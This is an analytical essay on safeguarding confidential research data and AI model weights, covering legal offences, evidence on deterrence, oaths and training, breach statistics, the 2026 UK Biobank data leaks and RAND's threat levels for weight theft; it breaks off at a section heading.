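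Trade secret law also differs from a statistics act in what it protects, which is the owner's investment and not the people whom a stolen model could harm. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A company that relaxed its security and relied on criminal law instead might lose trade secret protection for its weights. Non-disclosure agreements help to show that the company took reasonable measures, so they support a prosecution as well as a lawsuit. Stealing an old model that is still dangerous but no longer commercially valuable might not be an offence under this law.

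In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It promised a replacement, but no new control specific to weights appears to have followed. Other export rules can still cover a transfer to a foreign military, for example, so the twenty-year maximum sentence may apply in some cases.

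### What an accreditation law for weights would have to define

No country appears to have a public body that accredits people to handle model weights, or a specific offence of disclosing the weights. European Union law has some elements of such a system. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can request access for them. The Act requires confidentiality but does not make it a crime for an expert to leak information. Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators grant "vetted researcher" status for access to the internal data of large online platforms. Beers and Toner mention a similar American proposal, in which the National Science Foundation would vet projects that use social media data.

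AI companies themselves accredit the outside researchers who work with their model weights. Reuters reports that experts consider this a threat to independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers voluntary principles based partly on auditing in other high-stakes industries, but describes them as a minimal starting point. Clubic reports that Anthropic compares outside reviewers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though the company admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that American bank examiners work under statute and can go to prison for up to a year for disclosing borrowers' names without permission.

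A legislature that wanted such an offence for weights would first have to define the protected material. The abandoned export rule used the amount of computation in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger as smaller models improve. A test based on dangerous capabilities would fit the harm better, but evaluators might disagree about whether a model met it. The definition would also have to include altered copies, because a thief who compresses a model or trains it further changes the numbers in the file but still has most of what she wanted. A model distilled from another model's answers contains none of the original weights, and including it would turn a rule for trusted insiders into a much wider law about copying.

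A law protecting weights would also need to forbid a different act. Statistics acts punish disclosure, which for weights is usually too late. If removing weights from an approved system were an offence, whether or not anyone else received them, prosecutors could act earlier. The offence could cover recklessness, as section 66 does. It would also have to apply to every company employee with access, as Title 13 applies to both Census Bureau staff and sworn outsiders, because employees are most of the people who can reach the weights.

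Evaluators would need a firm exception for reporting danger. American trade secret law protects people who confidentially tell the government or a lawyer about a suspected crime, but a model can behave alarmingly even when no one has broken the law. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing the three researchers was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. If sharing any confidential information about a model had been a crime, people in their position might have faced prosecution. An offence limited to the weights would avoid most of that risk, because a whistleblower can describe what a model did without sharing its weights.

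It would be harder to decide how a law against releasing model weights should treat the developer that owns them. The Census Bureau may not publish a person's census return, whereas Meta may publish the weights of its models. If the offence is meant to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them, it makes little sense to imprison an evaluator for releasing a file that the company could lawfully post the next day. The legislature would have to restrict what developers may publish as well, or accept that the offence mainly protects their property.

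## Experiments and studies on whether penalties, oaths and training change behaviour

The British and American rules, and the contracts at AI companies, rely on penalties, promises or training to influence what people do with confidential material. Nobody seems to have tested their effect on accredited researchers in an experiment. The closest evidence comes from research on crime, surveys of employees, a trial in an American hospital, and games in which people can lie for small sums of money.

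### Certainty and severity

Research on crime, which the American criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed in a 2013 essay, suggests that people respond much more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. In the deterrence model, by contrast, doubling either has the same effect. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, the NIJ, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

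Nagin narrows the claim in his later review, *Deterrence*, where he argues that the certainty of being caught deters people, not the severity of the punishment. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Report Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension Not Severity of Punishment*, he drew on scholarship since the 1960s and five leading studies from the past two decades. A review published by NSI (2024), an American consultancy, adds the speed of punishment, which it ranks below certainty and above severity. It also cautions that people's estimates of risk often affect whether they break rules, "although not always".

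If Nagin is right, a data service's chance of noticing a breach deters researchers more than its readiness to punish one. Never having prosecuted anyone may then weaken deterrence less than being unable to tell when a researcher photographs the screen, and the gap between the British and American maximum sentences would hardly matter.

But most of this research is about ordinary crime and policing, so it is weak evidence about academics. Academics have more to lose than most people who commit such crimes, so the severity of a penalty might matter more to them. They may also have no idea how likely their data service is to catch them, since they have probably never heard of it catching anyone.

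### Surveys of employees and security rules

Employees who must follow their organisation's information security rules are a closer match. Trang and Brendel (2019) conducted a meta-analysis of research on them, because individual studies had produced conflicting results on whether sanctions work. They found that sanctions had an overall effect on violations, but that the effect depended on the context of the study.

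Some of these surveys contradict the criminology. *Do it or else*, which studied an organisation with a robust security programme, found that employees who expected severe sanctions were more likely to say they would follow the rules. The perceived certainty of sanctions made no significant difference. Perhaps nearly everyone in such an organisation expects to get caught, so answers about certainty vary too little to predict anything.

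A survey at a medical centre in Taiwan, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, partly fits that explanation. The more closely staff thought the hospital monitored their computers, the less the certainty of sanctions affected their intention to comply. The survey used a convenience sample from one hospital, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

The main weakness of both surveys is that they measure intentions. An employee rates how likely she is to follow the rules and, in the same questionnaire, how severe or certain the sanctions are. If she wants to seem conscientious, she may give high ratings to everything, which would produce a correlation even if sanctions had no effect on her. Some survey evidence also suggests that security training and monitoring influence employees less when they spend more days outside the office. That would count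 against home access, but this evidence is also self-reported.

### A warning by email

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a randomised trial that measured staff behaviour at a large American academic medical centre. In the first seven months of 2018, a monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. The trial randomly assigned 219 of them to receive an email that same night, saying that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work reason and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

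Four of the staff who got the email (2%) committed another violation. Among those who did not get it, 90 (40%) did, and they committed 326 further violations between them. The email did not change the official penalty, but it showed staff that someone was watching and would react quickly, which is roughly what Nagin's view would predict to be effective.

In the group without the email, the system recorded everything staff did, but nobody told them, and two in five carried on. The trial suggests that audit logs can replace a guard or a camera, as defenders of remote access argue, provided that users soon find out that somebody reads the logs.

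The trial has several limitations. Its title page calls it "nonrandomized", though the text describes random selection, and Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals. The email may also have worked partly by teaching staff the rule. Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the first one, so many of these staff were perhaps following the case of a relative or colleague and did not think this was wrong. Everyone in the trial had already broken the rule once, so the trial provides little evidence about preventing a first offence, and a single offence is enough to steal a model's weights.

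### Oaths

An oath might work without any threat, by making it harder for people to lie and still think well of themselves. In *Truth-telling under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2018) asked people to sign a voluntary oath before giving them a chance to lie. The wording of the task was either neutral or made it plain that a false answer was a lie. The oath halved the number of falsehoods when the wording was explicit, but had a weaker effect when it was neutral. People under oath also took longer to decide.

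In many such experiments, the experimenters cannot tell who lied. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, online workers flipped a coin in private and reported the number of heads. An honest person gets ten heads in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, so experimenters can still estimate how much a group is lying. Young people and men were more likely to exaggerate.

The best-known finding in this field turned out to be false. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in *PNAS* that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage figures from customers of a car insurer. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not replicate the effect. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by behavioural scientists, published strong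 evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper.

The largest experiment on oaths since then is the work of Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. The team tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, using a game about tax:

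1. Participants sorted numbers into odd and even against the clock and earned up to about £1.
2. Most of them saw an oath, either before the sorting or just before the next step, and could tick a box or retype it. A control group saw no oath.
3. They reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross.

Someone who earned £1 could therefore keep an extra 35p by reporting nothing, with no penalty for doing so. The table shows results for some of the oaths. Compliance is the average share of their actual earnings that people reported.

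| Oath | Compliance | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Promise made to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| Promise that adds that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Promise to report income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |

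On average, the oaths raised compliance by 3.9 percentage points. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, of between 4.5 and 8.5 points. The average effect in an earlier meta-analysis of 124 effects was about three times as large as the average here, but that meta-analysis showed signs that researchers had left their failures unpublished.

Solemn language seems to have added nothing. The most effective oaths named the act in question or said that it was forbidden, but none did significantly better than the plain promise after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. This gives data services a weak reason to use a declaration that names specific acts, such as photographing the screen or lending a password, instead of a general promise to protect confidentiality.

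People were also slightly more honest, by about three points, when they took the oath just before reporting than when they took it before the sorting. The team considered this difference too small to matter, but the two timings were only a few minutes apart. Nobody knows how much of an oath's effect survives the five years that British accreditation lasts. A short reminder at each login would be closer to what the experiment tested.

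A more basic difference is that the Census Bureau's oath carries a threat of prison, while the experiment tested promises alone. Some of the experts who designed the experiment had suggested adding punishment to an oath, but the team dropped external additions like this from its shortlist because it could not also test them without an oath.

Earlier research by the same group suggests that oaths work less well when people also feel committed to someone else. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven preregistered studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. An oath cut the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. When participants also felt committed to another person, for example because they shared the winnings, the reduction was only about 5%, which could easily have been chance. Researchers who share data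 improperly often feel a similar commitment to the person they share it with. Five Safes' *What is a Safe Person?* lists excuses that academics give for letting in unauthorised users, including "They are working with me; I trust them."

### Training

Safe researcher courses have become more important as services move from safe rooms to remote desktops. Wiltshire (2024) describes this shift in *Developing canonical ‘safe researcher’ training materials for trusted research environments*. The older courses relied on threats. Ritchie, Green and colleagues, in *Lessons learned in training ‘safe users’ of confidential data*, call this the "policing" model and trace its assumptions to economic theories of crime, the same tradition as the deterrence model. In 2017 ONS commissioned Elizabeth Green and Felix Ritchie to design a replacement, which became Britain's Safe Researcher Training.

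*Using Pedagogical and Psychological Insights to Train Analysts Using Confidential Data* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) describes how the training works. Trainers open with a quiz in which several answers are plausible, so that participants have to debate them. Later they hand out cards describing imaginary colleagues and ask whom the group would trust with confidential data. This exercise is meant to reveal biases, such as excusing a top researcher who breaks the rules. The course covers little law, because Green and Ritchie believe that legal detail mainly reassures data owners and that threats make researchers stop listening.

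That belief may be right, but their evidence for it is thin. They argue that academics act from personal interest in their work, and cite a 2015 paper by Kim and Kim. Going by its title, that paper studied elderly Koreans learning English. (They even write that fines and prison "are effective" for controlling researchers, presumably a slip for "ineffective".)

Green and Ritchie's evidence about the course itself covers trainees' knowledge and, to some extent, their attitudes, but not breaches. All trainees take the same test. About 5% fail, a rate that has barely changed since the course began, and scores do not differ significantly between the organisations that teach the course. Green and Ritchie take this as a sign that the material is robust. However, they report that some trainers disliked the discussion exercises and went back to teaching right and wrong answers. If trainees do equally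 well whichever way they are taught, the test probably isn't measuring the change in attitude that the course was designed to produce.

Their evidence on attitudes is a review of about fifteen people they had trained in the same way for another project. Three years later, the trainees remembered almost nothing specific, but they had absorbed the attitudes and were passing them on. This is encouraging, but the group was tiny, there was no comparison group, and the trainers wrote up the result themselves.

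Green and Ritchie state that none of the organisations providing data services collects formal data on whether users comply after the course, partly because non-compliance is hard to define. The training could be very effective at preventing mistakes, and it would be surprising if it did nothing, but nobody has the figures to show it. The hospital counted unauthorised access with an ordinary monitoring system, so a service that logs every session could at least start counting breaches.

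### From 35p to a bribe

Accredited researchers differ from the people in these experiments. They use their own names and have careers to lose, so a credible chance of getting caught should worry them more than it worries anonymous online workers. But they are probably already more honest than average, which leaves less for an oath or a course to improve. In the tax game, the oaths improved men's honesty more than women's, apparently because the women were already more honest.

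The results are much harder to extend to a large bribe. The most participants could gain in the tax game was about 36p. A £50,000 bribe is roughly 140,000 times as much, and the data don't show how an oath's effect changes as the potential gain increases. Even with the best oath, nearly one person in five cheated for pennies. The results are even less applicable to threats, because no ethics board would approve an experiment that frightened a participant's family to test whether the participant kept a promise.

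Suppose, generously, that an oath still halved the risk at high stakes. That would be worth a lot to a data service, where half as many breaches means roughly half as much harm. It would be worth less to a company guarding a model's weights. If each of 100 people with access had a 1% chance of leaking them (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the oath cut each person's chance to 0.5%, this would fall only to

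1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Cutting the number of people with access from 100 to 50 would have almost exactly the same effect without depending on anyone's conscience.

### What a field test would compare

A decisive test would randomly assign accredited researchers with similar projects to work in a safe room or at home. Within each group, the service would promptly notify half of the researchers whenever an auditor had reviewed their sessions, and leave the other half with only the usual undertaking. It could also vary the penalty, for instance by telling some researchers that a first breach means a four-month suspension and others that it means twelve months. If notified researchers at home behaved as well as those in the safe room, that would be good evidence that detection can replace physical supervision. If longer suspensions improved behaviour, that would suggest that severity matters more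 than criminologists think.

The test would have to measure conduct the same way in both places. The service could plant invented records that no project needs, such as an entry for a celebrity, and count the researchers who open them. It could also have a stranger ask researchers for their logins, and make unannounced checks for phones. Researchers would need to agree in advance to tests of this general kind.

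A trial like this is feasible for common misconduct. If 2% of researchers working in the safe room broke a rule each year, a service would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4% among those working at home. Britain has enough accredited researchers for that. But if one in 10,000 would sell the data when working in the safe room and two in 10,000 when working at home, each group would need about 235,000 people, far more than any accreditation scheme has. Evidence about people who sell secrets, or whom a foreign government recruits, has to come from cases investigators have uncovered.

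## Breach records of data services and the UK Biobank leaks

Data services publish detailed rules for punishing researchers, but very little about how often they have applied them. ADR UK (2025), a programme that funds research on government records, reports that about 1,900 of ONS's accredited researchers are working on about 800 projects at any given time. It also gives figures for datasets, awards and the audience for online talks, but not for breaches.

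### What the services disclose

The Research Accreditation Panel, which oversees accreditation under the Digital Economy Act, is the obvious body to hold a count of breaches. After delays to several projects, it discussed in June 2025 how ONS handles the risk that researchers could re-identify people, but the UK Statistics Authority's minutes record no case of re-identification. In December it reviewed the accreditation service's figures for the year, and the minutes of that meeting record no breach, sanction or prosecution.

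A consistent count of incidents may not exist. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the panel did not back a formal procedure for secure environments to report incidents until September 2025, eight years after the Act, with reporting to start that December. The official presenting the procedure preferred reports "as soon as is practical" to a fixed deadline. Panel members suggested extending it to researchers, and officials agreed to consider this.

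An earlier British scheme, the Administrative Data Research Network, kept a central record of breaches, but not a public one. Its *Breaches policy and procedures* (2015) gave staff 24 hours to suspend everyone on an affected project, 72 hours to investigate and 48 hours to decide on a penalty. One manager logged every case, and summaries went to the researchers, their employers and, where appropriate, the data owners. The policy acknowledged that the network placed "a certain amount of trust" in its users, especially those working remotely with little direct supervision.

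An outside observer can miss most of the data breaches that an organisation knows about. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that NHS trusts had investigated 2,914 patient data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 of them to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Anyone who counted only the ICO's cases would have missed about six in seven. These were not breaches by accredited researchers, and many were perhaps too minor to refer.

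The evidence on prosecutions is just as thin. Desai and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they knew of no national statistics office, American offices included, that had pursued a criminal case against a researcher. However, that was before the Digital Economy Act, and it reflects what three well-connected people had heard. The panel's minutes add little, since the panel approves projects and environments and doesn't bring charges. It is plausible that nobody has been prosecuted under section 66, and no sworn outsider under Title 13, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

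### How much a clean record would prove

Suppose that the Secure Research Service had detected no serious breach in five years. The zero is an assumption, because neither ADR UK nor the panel gives a real count. With 1,900 active researchers, five years make 9,500 researcher-years. If each researcher has a chance *r* of committing a detected breach in any year, the chance of seeing none at all is

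(1 − *r*)⁹⁵⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, it is about 3 divided by the number of researcher-years:

*r* ≈ 3 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 0.03% a year

So a record with no serious breaches would still be compatible with a true rate of about three every five years. The bound also assumes that the service detects every breach. If it detects only a fraction *d*, the bound on the true rate is 3 ÷ (9,500 × *d*). If it detects one breach in ten, the bound is 0.3% a year, or about 30 breaches in five years.

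The table shows how the bound changes with the number of detected breaches. The lower rows use 4.7 and 7.8 in place of the 3. These are the corresponding figures from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events.

| Breaches detected in five years | All breaches detected | One in ten detected | One in a hundred detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% a year | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
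| 3 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |

The detection rate, *d*, affects the bound more than the number of known breaches does. Three known breaches instead of none raise the bound less than threefold, but if a service misses nine breaches out of ten, the bound must be ten times higher. Nobody knows *d*, though it must be much lower for a photographed screen than for a suspicious query in the logs.

Even a perfectly measured rate describes only the temptations that researchers have actually faced. If nobody has ever offered them money for data, a service with one bribable researcher and a service with 500 will have the same clean record. In the language of probability, a record is evidence for strong safeguards only if it is more likely under strong safeguards than under weak ones. But when nobody has tried to steal anything,

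P(no thefts | strong safeguards) = P(no thefts | weak safeguards) = 1

and the record gives no reason to prefer either explanation. When somebody does try, they won't approach researchers at random. They will look for the one in debt, or the one who leaves a password on a sticky note, so the average over 1,900 people is the wrong figure for predicting what happens next.

### UK Biobank: a contract in place of a secure setting

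UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers. Since 2012 it has shared the data, without names, addresses or NHS numbers, with researchers around the world. UK Biobank (2026), a report by a committee that the charity's board set up, describes the original safeguards under the headings of the Five Safes. For "safe people", UK Biobank vetted every researcher. For "safe settings", it relied on a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, instead of a setting it could control. The researcher's institution promised to protect the data, not pass them to anyone else, and delete its copies when the project ended.

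To pass the vetting, an institution must have a record of genuine health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check that each researcher belongs to a recognised organisation and run the name through sanctions software. Institutions then confirm every year that they comply with the contract.

Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank gave researchers on more than 4,000 projects data to download to their own systems. It opened an online platform to all researchers in 2021 but still let them download everything except whole genome sequences. In 2024 it made the platform the default. That October, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants unfounded claims in The Guardian* (2024) assured volunteers that researchers "will no longer download de-identified data".

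The platform did not fully support that assurance. It blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank had supplied, but researchers could still export their results. Someone could copy participants' records into a new file, label it as results and export it. The rules forbade this, and researchers had to take a course that explained them, but nobody checked the files.

UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked output checks. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until checks were in place. Manual checking would have needed more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank was buying an automated system for 2027. Meanwhile, it kept the platform open for the data already there.

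### Records on public code sites

The downloaded copies led to leaks that were probably accidental. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with it, mostly to the code-sharing site GitHub. After The Guardian reported the leaks in March 2026, UK Biobank said the researchers had included the data unintentionally. This is believable, since researchers gain nothing from exposing records and could lose their access. Still, anyone could have copied the data while it was online.

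UK Biobank's main remedy is to reduce the number of copies that researchers could upload by mistake. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects still held downloaded data, and the last of them was not due to finish until April 2027. About 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deleting theirs. Neither a missing reply nor a confirmation proves whether an institution kept the data. The contract allows audits, and the committee has recommended using them.

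### Three listings on a shopping site

On 14 April 2026 an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff examined more than 160 Xianyu listings. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers.

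Staff posed as a buyer and obtained screenshots from that seller. They could trace records to particular projects, apparently because each project receives its own pseudonyms for the participants. The table lists the explanations UK Biobank received.

| Listing | Traced to | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login |
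| 2 | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and China-Japan Union Hospital, from a screenshot; Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, from the dataset | Unresolved |
| 3 | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a researcher's account |

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data and then exported them from the platform, the route that output checks would have guarded.

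If the hospitals' accounts are right, at least two of the sellers had never registered for the project. Early reports gave a different impression. Associated Press' *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026) quotes the technology minister, Ian Murray, telling Parliament that three institutions had legitimately downloaded the data, though UK Biobank later called downloading the data from its platform a clear breach of its policy. Tech Digest's *UK Biobank health data on sale in China, UK government confirms* (2026) reported that researchers bound by the contract had put the data up for sale.

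UK Biobank warns that it has had little chance to verify these accounts of what happened, and an institution facing a ban has an interest in blaming someone outside the project. It is also unclear whether the registered researchers lent their logins or had them stolen, which greatly affects how much they are at fault. UK Biobank is reviewing activity logs going back to mid-2024, but the logs may be incomplete.

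The listings were public, yet UK Biobank's own controls did not find them. The charity was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, and the platform's operator watched for unusual downloads. The independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that without the tip-off, the charity might never have known about them. So *d*, as defined above, was low even for data on open sale. If two of the sellers were unregistered, a breach rate per approved researcher also leaves them out of the denominator.

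### Sanctions, and a platform closed to everyone

UK Biobank banned the individuals it considered responsible and four hospitals: Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union. It may revisit the last two bans after it finishes investigating the second listing. Second Xiangya is part of Central South University, which has approved projects of its own. UK Biobank asked the university for assurances about the hospital but did not announce a ban on the university. By comparison, the UK Data Service's penalties for sharing controlled data include suspending the whole institution for five years.

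A criminal penalty is possible but looks unlikely. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators asked about a possible offence by a third party under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. That section covers knowingly or recklessly obtaining or disclosing personal data without the data controller's consent, and the maximum penalty is a fine. The two-year prison term in the Digital Economy Act does not apply, because UK Biobank shares its data under contract rather than under that Act. Any suspects also appear to be in China, where a British court would find it hard to reach them.

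Researchers who had done nothing wrong also lost access. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and notified 28,582 researchers. It expected to reopen in early May, but the closure lasted longer, and researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects at risk. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), the charity announced on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform secure. In mid-November, Caixin reported that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control NHS data.

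SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists the new controls, which include manual checks on exported files, compulsory two-factor authentication and a 15-minute limit on inactive sessions. UK Biobank still bars some researchers who have not removed participants' data from their private code repositories.

Computer Weekly's *Medical data of half a million Britons on sale in China* also reports that UK Biobank planned to limit the size of exported files. AI companies use a similar control to protect model weights, where it works better because the files are much larger. A table with 100 values for each of 500,000 people takes up about 250 megabytes at five bytes a value, while the full Llama 3.1 405B file is more than 3,000 times as large. A size limit that allows ordinary research results might let through much of the table but would stop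 the weights.

### Would a heavier penalty have helped?

A heavier penalty could have done little to prevent the leaks on code-sharing sites if the researchers did not realise they were publishing records. The remedy for such leaks is to train researchers and, above all, to give them no copy of the data to upload. A penalty makes more sense for someone who refuses to take data down after a warning, because the exposure is then no longer accidental.

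The Xianyu sellers acted deliberately, so a penalty could in principle have deterred them. But UK Biobank's main penalty was loss of access, which matters little to a postgraduate or temporary employee who never had it. Their employers could discipline them, though UK Biobank does not report whether any did. The penalty is more serious for a registered colleague who shares a login as a favour, because they risk losing access to data they could use throughout their career. A credible threat might persuade that colleague not to share the login, provided the service could detect the sharing.

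The lack of a secure setting was therefore probably the more serious weakness. An output check applies to a file no matter who is using the computer, so it does not depend on the seller having signed an agreement or feared a penalty. A staffed safe room would also have been an obstacle, because the two unregistered people would have had to come in person and pass as someone else. Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, but a colleague who willingly shares a password can also share the code.

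UK Biobank says that once it has output checks, an incident like this should no longer be possible. That is reasonable for a file of half a million records, but smaller leaks could still occur, for example if a user photographed the screen. The committee also raises the possibility that an AI model trained on participants' data could reproduce that data when prompted. A researcher who exported such a model's weights might export records along with them, and a checker looking for rows of patient data wouldn't see them. Checks on the platform also can't protect the copies that researchers downloaded before 2024.

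The UK Biobank leaks are weaker evidence against the kind of home working that ONS allows, because ONS checks results before they leave its service and UK Biobank did not. The leaks show how vetting and a contract performed without that check, not how often accredited researchers misbehave when it is in place.

### UK Biobank's defence and its critics

In its defence, UK Biobank says that it supplied no direct identifiers, that Alibaba removed the listings quickly, and that it believes nobody bought the data. Murray also told Parliament that nobody had bought it. Downloading was the normal way to share research data in 2012, when today's secure platforms did not exist. The open approach has also been productive. UK Biobank counts more than 22,000 researchers and 18,000 published papers. Nature's *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026) also defended open data, provided the information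 can be kept safe.

By 22 May, 158 volunteers had confirmed that they were withdrawing from UK Biobank, about one in 2,700 of those it could contact. Earlier press reports about researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals.

UK Biobank has weaker support for its estimate of how unlikely identification is. It knows of no case in which a researcher or outsider re-identified a volunteer without the volunteer's cooperation, and expresses this as a rate below one in 500,000 over 14 years. By the calculation used earlier, zero cases among 500,000 people gives an upper bound of three in 500,000, or about one in 167,000, and this assumes that UK Biobank would have heard of every case. A person who recognises a neighbour in the data has no reason to report it. The records could include sex, month and year of birth, and lifestyle habits, and Murray would not guarantee that nobody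 could be identified. The committee itself found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and recommended outside research.

UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, had promised volunteers a "comprehensive and forensic" review, but *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, says that the investigation was neither. The committee's membership gives this complaint some support. Its chair also leads UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives it interviewed. However, the committee also included two external members of another UK Biobank committee, hired an independent expert, and published findings that embarrassed the charity.

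Politicians argued more about nationality. Richard Tice of Reform UK asked whether UK Biobank should ban Chinese researchers, and Murray replied that thousands of them had used the data safely since 2012. Like any clean record, this one may be incomplete, since UK Biobank could not have known about exports that nobody reported. But banning researchers from one country would not have closed the gap in the platform, which was open to researchers in more than 60 countries. It would also have excluded the person who probably sent the tip-off.

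Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that reviewing researchers before granting access is not enough, and that institutions should remain accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. The Associated Press quotes Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, who complained that the cost of maintaining infrastructure for projects like UK Biobank is an "afterthought" and called for continued investment in keeping it safe. Continuing oversight depends on such investment because it needs staff, and UK Biobank had put off manual checks that would have required 80 people.

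In July the Department of Health and Social Care issued *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance on how organisations should give approved users access to genetic data. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that the guidance centres on the Five Safes. UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework when it treated a signed contract as a safe setting, the kind of self-assessment that Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts had warned about in 2020.

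## State-backed theft: threat assessments and court cases

The people who offered UK Biobank's records on a shopping site presumably hoped for a modest profit. A government that wanted a leading AI model's weights could pay a researcher far more, threaten her family, or steal her password and act without her cooperation. Public evidence on such thefts consists mostly of experts' estimates of what governments can do, and of court cases against the few people investigators have caught.

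### Five classes of attacker

A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Its team interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and looked for evidence that somebody had already used each method. The report also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes a security level meant to stop each class. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, SL5, is named after the highest level.

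In broad terms, the levels ask for the following:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The basic precautions of any careful office |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Thorough company practice, such as controlled entry and security training |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Far fewer people with access, and a programme to spot insiders |
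| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Closer vetting and monitoring, with stronger protection of the machines |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolated facilities, with strict control of what goes in and out |

To build the levels, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Defences against an attack start at the lowest level where the attack scores above 1. In a hypothetical case, if planting an agent among the staff scored 1 for the first three classes and 3 for the fourth, defences against it would start at level 4. Defences against eight of the 38 attacks do start at level 4, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore those attacks.

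The threat of punishing a researcher is relevant to only a handful of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists. Bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired rely on a person who might fear prison. Most of the others, such as exploiting a software flaw, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking into the building, need no cooperation from anyone with authorised access. RAND's list also includes "organizationally approved access", and a scheme that accredits outsiders would create more such access.

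The scores are judgements, and RAND describes them as a rough centre of expert opinion rather than an average. They are probably least reliable on the question that matters most here, because the experts' answers about recruiting people and getting into buildings varied widely, and they disagreed more about strong attackers than about weak ones. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking. Only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats, but the experts as a group generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

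RAND thinks its estimates may be too low. Many national security experts told its team that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is plausible, but people outside government cannot check it.

The weight leaks that RAND does cite, one irreversible leak of a leading model and arguably a second, did not require state backing. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers approved case by case, and a copy was circulating online about a week later. In early 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Both leaks apparently came through outsiders the developer had trusted. This weakens the case for the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* to let credentialed researchers download risky models, although Meta's screening was light and a stricter scheme might do better.

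### Where the supervised room returns

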